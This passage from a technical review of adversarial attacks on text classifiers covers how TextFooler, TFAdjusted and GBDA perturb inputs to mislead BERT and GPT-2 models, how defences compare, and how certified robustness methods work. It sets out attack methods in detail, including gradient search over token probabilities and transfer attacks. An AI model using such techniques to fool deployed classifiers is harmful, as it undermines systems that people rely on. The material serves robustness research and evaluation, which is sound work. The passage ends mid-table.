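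Even when the average rating is 4, most raters could still reject some individual texts. The second study included only texts that had already passed the word threshold, so it doesn't support using the 0.98 threshold with a looser limit on words.

Sources conflict on which sentence encoder the 0.98 threshold applies to. Morris and colleagues name a BERT encoder trained for sentence similarity in their paper, but the Universal Sentence Encoder in the notes to their code. Chiang and Lee also list the Universal Sentence Encoder for TFAdjusted, with a 15-word window. Anyone reusing the threshold needs to know the encoder because, as Morris points out, different similarity models may score on different scales, so a cosine of 0.98 could be stricter for one encoder than for another.

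TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends that researchers derive their thresholds from human evaluation.

### Results with the stricter constraints

The table compares TextFooler and TFAdjusted attacks on BERT. The researchers did not collect human ratings for the two sentence-pair datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI.

| Measure | Attack | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
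|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1–5) | TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| | TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Texts with added errors | TextFooler | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% | 26.7% | 20.1% |
| | TFAdjusted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judges' accuracy | TextFooler | – | – | 69.2% | – | – |
| | TFAdjusted | – | – | 58.8% | – | – |
| Attack success rate | TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
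| | TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

The meaning ratings rose to about 4 on all three review datasets, with Yelp just below 4. Judges still told altered sentences from real ones slightly better than chance. The number of added grammatical errors is zero by construction, because LanguageTool both filtered the texts and counted the errors.

TextFooler's success rates on the three review datasets match, to the decimal, the rates implied by Jin and colleagues' published accuracies, so they may not come from new runs. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's search and constraints on MR themselves, the attack succeeded on 91.1% of inputs, which would make the drop about 80 points instead of 76.

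They also print ten randomly chosen attempts on MR. TextFooler succeeded in nine and TFAdjusted in one, where it changed a film's "some clever bits" to "some clever traits". TextFooler had changed the same phrase to "some clever smithereens". BERT had rated the original review as negative with only 60.8% confidence, so a small change was enough to flip the label.

TFAdjusted also changed BERT's rating of "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" from negative, which was correct, to positive by replacing "film" with "films". The new sentence is grammatical and still tells people not to watch. The change passed the grammar check because no other word has to agree with "film".

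Chiang and Lee found that TFAdjusted often replaced a word in a news item with another form of it, and that its swaps were often ungrammatical. They traced the pattern to the constraints. In one experiment, they measured how well word similarity separates true synonyms from other substitutes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is, by their account, a random guess. Word similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms and 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense, but only 0.433 against other forms of the same word. Those forms tend to be closer to a word than its synonyms are, so a higher threshold removes more of the synonyms.

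The sentence encoder has the same bias. When Chiang and Lee tested different kinds of substitute, other forms of the same word changed the sentence vector least. The strict thresholds therefore favour swaps such as "compares" for "compare", and LanguageTool misses many of the ungrammatical ones it should remove. The human ratings would not reveal the problem either, because the workers judged whether the meaning was preserved, and "compares" means much the same as "compare".

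### Which constraint had the most effect

Morris and colleagues removed the constraints one at a time and reran TFAdjusted to see how much each contributed. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
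| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

(The first MultiNLI figure is half a point lower than in the previous table. The paper does not explain the difference.)

Dropping the grammar check added only 0.5 to 1.8 points, while dropping the word threshold added 42 to 73. Grammar may still matter, because the word threshold leaves few candidates for the grammar check to remove, and the check misses many of the errors that remain. The experiment did not include a run with the grammar check as the only added constraint, which would show its effect more clearly.

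The last row also shows that a strict sentence threshold by itself can do little to constrain an attack. On IMDB, an attack limited by the grammar check and a sentence similarity threshold of 0.98 succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler with its much looser settings. If a paper reports only a high sentence threshold, its attack may therefore still have accepted many poor swaps.

On SNLI, removing the sentence constraint raised the attack's success rate from 7.2% to 31.2%, so this constraint affects short texts in TFAdjusted, unlike in TextFooler's recipe.

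### Separating the search from the constraints

To separate the effects of the search and the constraints, Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's greedy search and the genetic search under both TextFooler's and TFAdjusted's constraints, attacking BERT on 1,000 MR sentences.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy (TextFooler) | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
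| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | Greedy (TextFooler) | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

Changing the constraints moved the success rate by more than 80 points with both the greedy and the genetic search, while changing the search moved it by 3.9 points under TextFooler's constraints and 1.4 under TFAdjusted's. The search also had little effect on the quality of the texts. Under TFAdjusted's strict constraints, the average meaning rating was 4.06 with the greedy search and 4.11 with the genetic one, and judges spotted altered sentences with accuracies of 58.8% and 56.9%, respectively.

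The query counts show how small the search space had become under the strict constraints. TextFooler uses about 20 queries to rank the words in an MR sentence, one per word. That leaves roughly seven queries for testing swaps under the strict constraints, compared with nearly 60 under the loose ones. The genetic search used over 160 times as many queries as the greedy search and found only slightly more successful attacks, so the greedy search missed little that a more thorough one could have found among the same candidates.

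### Training on the altered texts

TextFooler produced 7,382 altered texts from the 9,595 sentences in MR's training set, and TFAdjusted produced 825. Morris and colleagues gave each altered text the label of its original sentence and added each set to a separate copy of the training data. They then trained BERT on each copy for ten passes, with each of five random seeds.

Training on TextFooler's texts slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while training on TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Wrong labels are a likely reason, because a sentence keeps its positive label even when a word swap turns praise into criticism. But TextFooler's set was nine times as large, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the texts' quality from the effect of their number.

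Neither set made BERT noticeably harder to attack. Alzantot and colleagues had also found no benefit from such training, but Jin and colleagues had reported one. Results varied considerably between random seeds and between passes through the data, so Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model on each dataset and seen an improvement by chance. Hauser and colleagues later prevented many attacks by adding attack-like data in a different way. With an extra processing step after training, they reduced the success rates of leading attacks to below 5%.

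### How robust BERT is

Morris and colleagues conclude from the fall in attack success that models are relatively robust to current synonym-swap attacks when the swaps must preserve meaning and grammar. Hauser and colleagues agree, and argue that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests.

Part of the fall is a correction to the earlier measurements. The swap of "pompous" for "powerful" is what Morris calls a second-order adversarial example, because the fault lay with the similarity constraint, not BERT. Removing such cases gives a fairer estimate of how often BERT fails.

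However, the stricter constraints also remove texts that BERT did misclassify. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. The new phrase is strange, but most readers would still take it as praise. A word-similarity threshold of 0.9 probably rules it out. The human labels in Jin and colleagues' study also suggest that many of TextFooler's texts were clumsy but valid. Whether such texts should count depends on the purpose of the test.

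The low success rates also depend on which words the attack can try. TFAdjusted considers at most 50 neighbours for each word, few of which are true synonyms, and its threshold also discards some good substitutes. With a better source of synonyms, the attack might mislead BERT more often without any loss of quality. The results therefore cannot set an upper limit on BERT's vulnerability to synonym swaps or other kinds of rewording. Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would handle whole-sentence paraphrases that met the same standards of meaning and grammar.

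## A defence benchmark with fixed perturbation budgets

TFAdjusted uses strict constraints to improve the altered texts, while a comparison of defences needs constraints so that the attacker has the same freedom against every model. Earlier tests of defences differed in where the synonyms came from, how often the attacker could query the model and how many words it could change. *Searching for an Effective Defender* fixed these as perturbation budgets and ran three attacks (TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack) against eleven defences.

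### The four limits

| Limit | AG News (44 words on average) | IMDB (208 words on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum sentence similarity | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Maximum share of changed words | 30% | 10% |
| Maximum substitutes per word | 50 | 50 |
| Maximum queries to the target model | 50 × number of words | 50 × number of words |

The benchmark uses the 0.84 similarity threshold from TextFooler's code, so many of its altered texts probably have the faults that human raters found in TextFooler's output.

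The query limit is the number of queries a greedy search needs to try every substitute for every word once, or 2,200 for an average news item and 10,400 for an average review. Greedy attacks rarely come near it. TextFooler averaged 317 queries per news item against undefended BERT, and no attack averaged more than 2,372 against any defence. The limit mainly excludes population-based searches. The genetic search in Morris and colleagues' comparison used over 3,000 queries on sentences of about 20 words, for which this limit would allow 1,000. The benchmark leaves out two such searches that were slow and weak under the limit when tested.

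To choose the two word limits, the researchers ran five attacks on undefended BERT and varied one limit at a time. On AG News, accuracy under attack fell as the number of substitutes grew, but hardly at all beyond 50, so they set the limit there. They chose the 30% and 10% caps in the same way. These values therefore mark the point where extra freedom stops helping an attacker, and the researchers did not ask readers at what point the texts become unacceptable.

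### Counting the permitted texts

Suppose an attacker may change at most m of a text's W words and has T substitutes for each. The number of texts within the budget, including the original, is

N = Σ C(W, k) Tᵏ, summed over k from 0 to m

where C(W, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of W. For a 20-word sentence with 50 substitutes per word, a 10% limit allows two changes:

1 + (20 × 50) + (190 × 50²) = 1 + 1,000 + 475,000 = 476,001

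A 30% limit allows six changes and about 6.1 × 10¹⁴ texts, roughly 1.3 billion times as many as the 10% limit, though a similarity threshold would remove some of them. With 1,000 queries, an attack can test about one in 476 of the texts under the 10% limit and a negligible share under the 30% limit. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence about the texts it never tried.

The effect of a percentage limit also depends on the text's length. For the seven-word headline "Oil prices fall as supply fears ease", a 10% limit allows 0.7 of a word, which in practice means no change. A 30% limit allows two changes, and one is enough to turn "fall" into "rise". The altered headline would still belong under business, so it is valid for a topic classifier, but it reports the opposite news.

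A 10% limit lets an attacker change 20 words in an average IMDB review, while a 30% limit allows 13 in an average AG News item. The lower percentage therefore permits far more texts, about 3.5 × 10⁶¹ against 6.4 × 10³². A long review can keep its correct label through a few bad swaps, but the attack chooses which words to change, and 20 well-chosen words may include most of those that express an opinion.

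### How the defences ranked

The table shows accuracy for undefended BERT and five of the defences. Data augmentation adds altered texts from a known attack to the training set. During training, FreeLB shifts the word vectors a small, bounded distance in the direction that most increases the model's error. FreeLB++, the researchers' own variant, removes that bound and takes more steps. SAFER and RanMASK classify many randomly changed copies of a text and combine the results; SAFER swaps in synonyms and RanMASK hides words.

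| Defence | AG News, no attack | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, no attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
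| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ ranks first in three of the four attack columns, but against BERT-Attack on AG News it ranks seventh of the eleven defences under the same four limits. BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from a language model rather than a list of neighbouring word vectors, so fixing the number of substitutes doesn't make two attacks equivalent.

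The ranking of the defences also differs between the datasets. Against TextFooler, data augmentation comes second on AG News and shares last place on IMDB. The datasets differ in word limit, text length and task, so the comparison cannot show which of these affects the ranking.

The benchmark has a gap because it did not rank the defences again under a different word limit or number of substitutes. The limits come from undefended BERT, for which the curves had flattened, but a defended model may fail only at higher limits. If a defence raised the share of words an attacker must change from 8% to 12%, it would look robust under IMDB's 10% cap but not under a 15% cap.

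The researchers varied what the defender knows about the budget. SAFER and two other defences, DNE and ASCC, train with a list of synonyms. The benchmark normally gives them a different list from the attacker's because nobody can dictate an attacker's vocabulary. When they trained with the attacker's own list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. These gains moved all three from below data augmentation to above it.

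Changing what the attacker can see had an even larger effect. When SAFER's copies voted on the class instead of averaging their scores, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. The votes are often nearly unanimous, so a greedy search can't detect when a swap weakens the model slightly. The researchers suspect that voting makes the model harder to search rather than more robust, and they recommend averaging when comparing defences.

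FreeLB has its own budget, which limits how far training may shift the word vectors. Raising that limit from 0.01 to 1 increased its accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8% and reduced accuracy on unaltered texts by only half a point, so the small limit normally used had made the defence less effective.

### Character budgets

A budget for typing errors usually limits the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character deletions, insertions and replacements that turn one text into another. A program can calculate it by comparing the two texts from the left. If the first characters match, it drops both. If they differ, it tries a deletion, an insertion and a replacement, counting each as one edit, and keeps the option with the lowest total. Inserting an "a" at the start of "typical" gives "atypical", so the distance between them is 1. A substitution-only budget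 would not permit this change, since the two words differ in length.

That single edit also reverses the meaning of the word. Changing "The film is not funny" to "The film is now funny" likewise takes one edit and reverses the meaning of the sentence. A one-edit limit allows this change but rules out the contraction "The film isn't funny", which keeps the original meaning but takes two edits (one deleted space and one replaced letter).

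Many single edits are harmless to readers. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. Their classifier correctly rated "you've seen them a million times" as negative, but changing "seen" to "sern" turned the rating positive. Any reader would mentally correct the typo.

The number of texts a character budget allows depends heavily on which edits it includes. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues allowed each letter only one substitute, a neighbour on the keyboard. The example has 26 letters, so one to three typos give 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 altered texts. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film review sentences, one such typo gives at most 206 texts, counting the original. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, allowed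 any character to be inserted, deleted or replaced, and one edit then gave up to 33,742 texts on a version of the same dataset.

### Proving that nothing within the budget works

A fixed budget makes the set of permitted texts finite and exactly defined, so researchers can go beyond running attacks and try to prove that no permitted text changes the model's prediction. Such a proof is called a certificate.

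When the perturbation budget is small, a program can check every permitted text, and this can reveal failures that an attack misses. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues trained an SST classifier on texts from HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose its edits. The model's accuracy was 74.9% against HotFlip with up to three typos. But when they checked every permitted text, the model classified only 25.8% of the test sentences correctly in all versions, so HotFlip had missed most of the failures. For word substitutions, where no sentence had more than 5,136 permitted texts, accuracy was 76.8% against HotFlip and 74.6% under the full check.

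*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* lets an attacker replace any number of words, using much the same substitutes as the genetic attack. The median IMDB review then has 10³¹ permitted texts and the largest has 10²⁷¹, which is too many to check exhaustively.

Both 2019 papers use interval bound propagation, which follows ranges of values through the network instead of individual texts. In the version for unlimited swaps, it works like this:

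1. For each word, take the vectors of the word and all its permitted substitutes. Record the lowest and highest value in each coordinate, which gives a box containing all of them.
2. For each layer of the network, calculate the lowest and highest output that any point in the incoming box could produce. Where a weight is positive, the lowest output uses the lowest input; where it is negative, the highest.
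3. At the end, compare the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the correct class still wins, no permitted text can change the prediction.

The method can fail to certify a model that is robust. Suppose "good" has the vector (0.8, 0.4), "fine" (0.5, 0.1) and "nice" (0.7, 0.3), and a one-layer classifier calculates 2a − 3b from the two coordinates and labels anything above zero as positive. The three words score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, so every swap is safe. The box around them runs from 0.5 to 0.8 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the second. The lowest score in the box is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2, so the proof fails, even though no word lies at the corner with that score.

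To handle a cap on the number of swaps, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues take the original sentence and every version with one swap as the corners of a shape, then stretch it away from the original by the number of swaps allowed. The stretched shape contains every text within the budget and far fewer others than boxes around every word, which would include texts in which all the words have changed at once. From the second layer on, the calculation uses boxes as before.

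These errors grow from layer to layer, so the model is trained to keep its ranges narrow by minimising a mixture of the ordinary loss and the worst loss that the bounds allow. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* reports the effect on a small convolutional network for IMDB. The method could certify 0.1% of the reviews after ordinary training and 74.2% after the special training. Under the genetic attack, the specially trained model's accuracy was 75.0%. The true figure must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, because the certificate gives a lower bound on robustness and the attack gives an upper bound. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

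*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for interval bounds on BERT, because the ranges widen exponentially with the number of layers. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews against word substitutions.

### Certificates for insertions and deletions

Interval bounds require a fixed number of inputs, so they suit substitutions but not insertions or deletions. Two methods from 2025 certify robustness to all three, measured by edit distance. Each gives a certified radius, the largest number of edits for which it can prove that the prediction stays the same.

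Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound how quickly a classifier's scores can change. If one character edit can change the winning class's lead over any other class by at most G, the certified radius is that lead divided by G, rounded down. With a lead of 2.5 and G = 1, two edits cannot change the prediction. To find G, they calculate how much each layer can magnify a difference and multiply the results. They also rescale each layer during training so that G never exceeds 1.

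For each dataset, the table gives their results for the training setting with the best two-edit certificates. Charmer is a character-level attack. The fake news figures come from only 50 articles.

| Dataset | No edits | All one-edit texts checked | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits | After Charmer, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
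| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% | 26.1% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 79.3% |
| IMDB | 69.6% | 61.0% | 28.7% | 6.8% | 52.2% |

The certificates fall well short of what the exhaustive check finds, except on the long fake-news articles. The classifiers are also weak because each has a single convolutional layer. For comparison, undefended BERT reaches 94.5% on AG News. The method does not yet work for transformers, the kind of network used in BERT and current language models, because no finite G exists for them. Its advantage is that certifying an AG News item takes only about a hundredth of a second, compared with 29 seconds for checking every one-edit text.

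Short texts were harder to certify. On SST-2, certified sentences averaged 127 characters and uncertified ones 98. A fixed number of edits can change a larger share of a short text, but a budget set as a percentage of length may allow no edits to it.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) works with whole words and uses RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Its classifier deletes words at random, classifies what is left, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose it deletes each word with a probability of 90%, and 95% of the shortened copies of a review are classified as positive. If an attacker replaces five words, all five are deleted from 0.9⁵ = 59% of the copies, which are then indistinguishable from copies of the original. At worst, the other 41% all change from positive to negative, which still leaves a majority of at least 95 − 41 = 54% positive.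 With six replacements the guaranteed share drops to 48%, so the certified radius is five. Insertions and deletions do less damage in this example.

Deleting nine words in ten would leave almost nothing of a headline, so AdaptDel raises the deletion rate with the length of the text. Beyond a certain length, the expected number of surviving words stays constant. On four datasets, including IMDB and Yelp, this increased the mean certified radius by over 50% on average compared with methods that use a fixed rate, and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most two points. The certificates are based on 4,000 random copies of each text and hold with 95% confidence, whereas those of Abad Rocamora and colleagues hold with certainty.

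The paper's headline figure is that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-word text and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that is only about five more changed words, because each further replacement multiplies the count by roughly a million.

*CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models, but its radius counts only changed tokens and so covers neither insertions nor deletions.

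### Permitted texts with a different correct answer

A certificate covers exactly the texts within the budget, whether or not they keep the original meaning. If a sentiment classifier rates "The film is not funny" as negative with a certified radius of one character, it is guaranteed to rate "The film is now funny" as negative too, which is a mistake. With five word edits and an unrestricted vocabulary, an attacker can turn almost any short recommendation into a warning. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues acknowledge the problem, calling edit distance "still a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

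Lists of synonyms narrow the budget but contain errors from the word vectors used to build them. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* considered a simpler defence that would treat all neighbouring words as the same word, including neighbours of neighbours. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The certificates allow only direct neighbours of each original word, but even these can be wrong, since most of the neighbours that Chiang and Lee examined were not synonyms. The proof also does not cover an attacker who uses a different list of synonyms.

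A higher certified accuracy is not always an improvement, because a classifier that gives every text the same answer has an unlimited certified radius. Abad Rocamora and colleagues produced nearly such a classifier when they tried penalising G during training instead of fixing it. In one setting on SST-2, the model with the strongest penalty had a certified accuracy of 55.7% at one edit, against 7.3% for their own method. The penalised model's ordinary accuracy was 56.2%, and always choosing the more common class would have scored 55.7%.

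## GBDA: language model entropy and similarity as penalties

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) introduced GBDA, short for Gradient-based Distributional Attack, in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. Similarity thresholds and perturbation budgets rule out some texts entirely. GBDA instead allows any text but penalizes low fluency and low similarity to the original, and its search weighs these penalties against its progress in misleading the model. The attack needs access to the target model's weights, whereas TextFooler needs only the model's output scores.

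### Searching over probabilities instead of words

A gradient gives the change in a loss when an input changes by a tiny amount. Words don't change by tiny amounts: "worry" can become "hell", but there is no word a hundredth of the way between them. GBDA therefore searches over probabilities. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it keeps a table Θ of n × V scores, and the softmax function turns the scores at each position i into probabilities:

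πᵢⱼ = exp(Θᵢⱼ) / Σᵥ exp(Θᵢᵥ)

At the start, the original token at each position has a score of 12 or 15, and every other token has a score of zero. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of about 76%, and a score of 15 gives it over 98%. The search can then make any token in the vocabulary more likely, because it isn't limited to a list of synonyms.

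Drawing a token from these probabilities would bring the original problem back, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the drawn token the same. The Gumbel-softmax method avoids this in two steps. It first adds a random number gⱼ to each score, calculated as −ln(−ln u) from a u drawn evenly between 0 and 1. With this particular noise, token j has the highest total with probability exactly πⱼ, so picking the highest total amounts to drawing a token. The method then replaces the picking with a second softmax, which is smooth:

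π̃ⱼ = exp((Θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

The temperature T controls how close the result is to a real draw. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and noise of −0.3, 1.2 and 0.1 have totals of 1.7, 2.2 and 0.1, so a real draw would pick the second token. At T = 1, the formula gives the tokens weights of 0.35, 0.58 and 0.07. At T = 0.1, the second token's weight is 0.99.

A transformer can process such a mixture because it first converts each token into a vector. GBDA gives it the weighted average of these vectors, here 0.35 of the first, 0.58 of the second and 0.07 of the third. The calculation is then differentiable from the scores in Θ to the model's output. The averaged vector doesn't belong to any word, though, so even when a mixture misleads the model, a corresponding real text may not.

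### The objective

GBDA minimises the following quantity, where E is the average over random draws of the noise:

L(Θ) = E[ A(π̃) + λₗₘ · nH(π̃) + λₛᵢₘ · (1 − R(x, π̃)) ]

The adversarial loss A is a margin loss, A = max(s_y − s_k + κ, 0), where s_y is the model's raw score for the correct class and s_k is its highest score for any other class. It reaches zero once a wrong class leads by κ. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), who use a similar loss in their gradient attack *TextGrad*, explain that the search can then spend its remaining steps on improving the text. They contrast this with the more common cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the model grows more confident in its wrong answer and so continues to compete with the fluency penalty.

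In the second term, H is language model entropy, extended to mixtures. At each position, the penalty is the cross-entropy between the mixture and the language model's prediction:

−Σⱼ π̃ᵢⱼ ln p(j | earlier tokens)

Suppose one position holds 0.7 of "worry" and 0.3 of "hell", and the language model gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01. Their negative logarithms are 3.00 and 4.61, so the penalty for the position is 0.7 × 3.00 + 0.3 × 4.61 = 3.48. Moving weight from "hell" to "worry" lowers the penalty smoothly. The earlier tokens are mixtures too, and they also enter the language model as averaged vectors. When every position holds a single token, the formula gives the ordinary entropy.

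The formula in the paper sums over positions instead of averaging them, which is why the term is nH. It therefore penalizes a clumsy word equally in long and short texts, whereas under a limit on average entropy or perplexity the word would count for less in a longer text. The penalty also applies to the text's total entropy, not just to any increase over the original's. A swap that makes the text more predictable than the original therefore lowers the loss, even if it changes the meaning.

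The language model must divide text into the same tokens as the target model. For classifiers built on GPT-2, Guo and colleagues used GPT-2 itself. BERT is not trained to predict the next token, so they trained a separate language model with BERT's vocabulary on Wikipedia articles.

The third term penalises dissimilarity. R is the recall version of BERTScore, with a weight for each token of the original:

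R = Σᵢ wᵢ maxⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the vectors that the fluency term's language model produces for the original and altered tokens. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for rarer tokens.

### How the weights settle the outcome

At each step, the search adds up the gradients of the three terms and adjusts every score in Θ accordingly. Suppose raising the score of "hell" by one unit would lower A by 0.9, raise the fluency sum by 0.4 and raise the dissimilarity by 0.004. With λₗₘ = 1 and λₛᵢₘ = 50, the net effect on the loss is −0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.3, so the search makes "hell" more likely. With λₛᵢₘ = 200, the net effect is −0.9 + 0.4 + 0.8 = +0.3, so the search makes it less likely.

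The same weight can determine which finished text has the lowest loss. The figures below are invented, with κ = 5 and λₗₘ = 1.

| Text | A | Fluency sum | Dissimilarity | Total, λₛᵢₘ = 20 | Total, λₛᵢₘ = 100 | Total, λₛᵢₘ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 55 | 0 | 66.0 | 66.0 | **66.0** |
| Candidate P | 0 | 60 | 0.08 | **61.6** | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| Candidate Q | 4 | 58 | 0.03 | 62.6 | **65.0** | 68.0 |

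P is the best text at a weight of 20 and Q at a weight of 100, with the switch at 40. The model misclassifies both. Q stays closer to the original than P does, but it has a loss of 4 because the wrong class leads by only 1 instead of the required 5. At a weight of 200, the best text is the original, so the attack fails.

Guo and colleagues fixed λₗₘ at 1 and used held-out data to choose λₛᵢₘ between 20 and 200 and κ from 3, 5 and 10. The attack's search ran for 100 steps, with ten random draws per step.

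### Drawing and testing the texts

After the search, GBDA draws tokens from the final probabilities, joins them into a text and runs the target model on it. It repeats this up to 100 times and stops at the first text the model misclassifies. Even if the model misclassifies only one text in twenty, an attack with up to 100 draws succeeds 99.4% of the time.

The target model's tokenizer may not split a text into the same tokens that the attack sampled. For example, the attack might sample "jui" and "cy", which form "juicy", but the tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues calculated all their results after retokenizing the texts.

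GBDA's gradient search can move all three words of "this film is" towards "these films are" at once, which a word-by-word search with a strict grammar check cannot do. But GBDA samples the word at each position independently. If the singular and plural words were equally likely at each position, only two of the eight possible combinations would agree in number.

GBDA applies both penalties to the mixtures during the search. It then checks only whether the text drawn from them makes the model answer wrongly, not whether that text is fluent or similar to the original.

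### Results on text classifiers

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The success rates below are calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the Universal Sentence Encoder embeddings of the original and adversarial texts. The search did not use this encoder.

| Dataset | GPT-2: success | GPT-2: similarity | BERT: success | BERT: similarity |
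|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (article topics) | 94.8% | 0.91 | 92.8% | 0.80 |
| AG News | 93.0% | 0.90 | 96.3% | 0.80 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 0.94 | 95.5% | 0.94 |
| IMDB | 91.9% | 0.98 | 98.1% | 0.96 |
| MultiNLI, second sentence altered | 96.6% | 0.82 | 93.5% | 0.82 |
| MultiNLI, first sentence altered | 86.5% | 0.88 | 86.6% | 0.86 |

GBDA's success rates are high, but the attack also has a lot of freedom. Its average cosine similarity on AG News is 0.80, well below the 0.98 that TFAdjusted requires.

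The texts also work against models that the search never saw. Guo and colleagues optimised Θ on GPT-2, then drew up to 1,000 texts per input and tested them on BERT. This test needs only BERT's predicted label. BERT's accuracy on AG News fell from 95.1% to 8.8%, after an average of 107 queries. Similarity was 0.69, lower than in the direct attack. With a lower λₛᵢₘ, the texts misled other models more easily but differed more from the originals.

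Guo and colleagues present 0.69 as better than the 0.57 they list for TextFooler. That comparison is doubtful because their TextFooler figures almost exactly match those Jin and colleagues had published, and that 0.57 may not be a true cosine. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues ran TextFooler themselves for *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), which introduced the Charmer attack, and measured an average cosine of 0.84 on AG News.

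They also ran GBDA with its default settings, and it succeeded on only 42.1% of AG News items, with an average similarity of 0.93. Hou and colleagues got 70.3% in a comparison that limited rival attacks to changing 25% of the words. On MultiNLI, all three groups found success rates above 93%. The most likely reason for the spread on AG News is that the groups gave similarity different weights or added different limits. Readers can at least see which texts an attack with a hard constraint would have rejected, but the success rate of a penalty-based attack means little unless they also know the weights and the quality of the resulting texts.

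The GBDA paper does not report what share of tokens the attack changes, and the attack's objective does not cap that share. In experiments by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, GBDA changed an average of 17.8 characters per AG News item, compared with 53.2 for TextFooler. But TextFooler succeeded on nearly twice as many items, and the additional ones were probably harder and needed more changes.

### What the fluency term does

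Guo and colleagues show the effect of the fluency term by comparing altered news items produced with and without it. One item begins "Turkey a step closer to Brussels" and reports that the European Commission will approve accession talks with Turkey. Without the fluency term, the headline became "Turkey a step closer to Uber", and the text mentioned the "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With it, the "eurozone Union" approved "accession talks with Barcelona". The second version changes three of 32 words and reads like a news report, although its content is nonsensical.

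An earlier version of the paper by Guo and colleagues has a second example, about a forecast that the number of personal computers would double. Without the fluency term, the attack inserted words such as "pensions" and "audits investors", which push the classifier from science towards business. With the fluency term, the attack changed "personal computers" to "personal consumers" and "PC Market" to "PC Index". The model also misclassified this text, but a reader might agree that it belongs under business.

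The fluency term therefore removes broken words but does not preserve the facts. The examples are hand-picked, and the paper gives no success rates or fluency scores for the attack without the term.

Hou and colleagues measured fluency with a larger version of GPT-2, which none of the attacks used. The table shows the average perplexity of texts that three attacks produced against BERT. BAE has no fluency penalty. It takes its substitutes from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides.

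| Dataset | GBDA | BAE | TextFooler |
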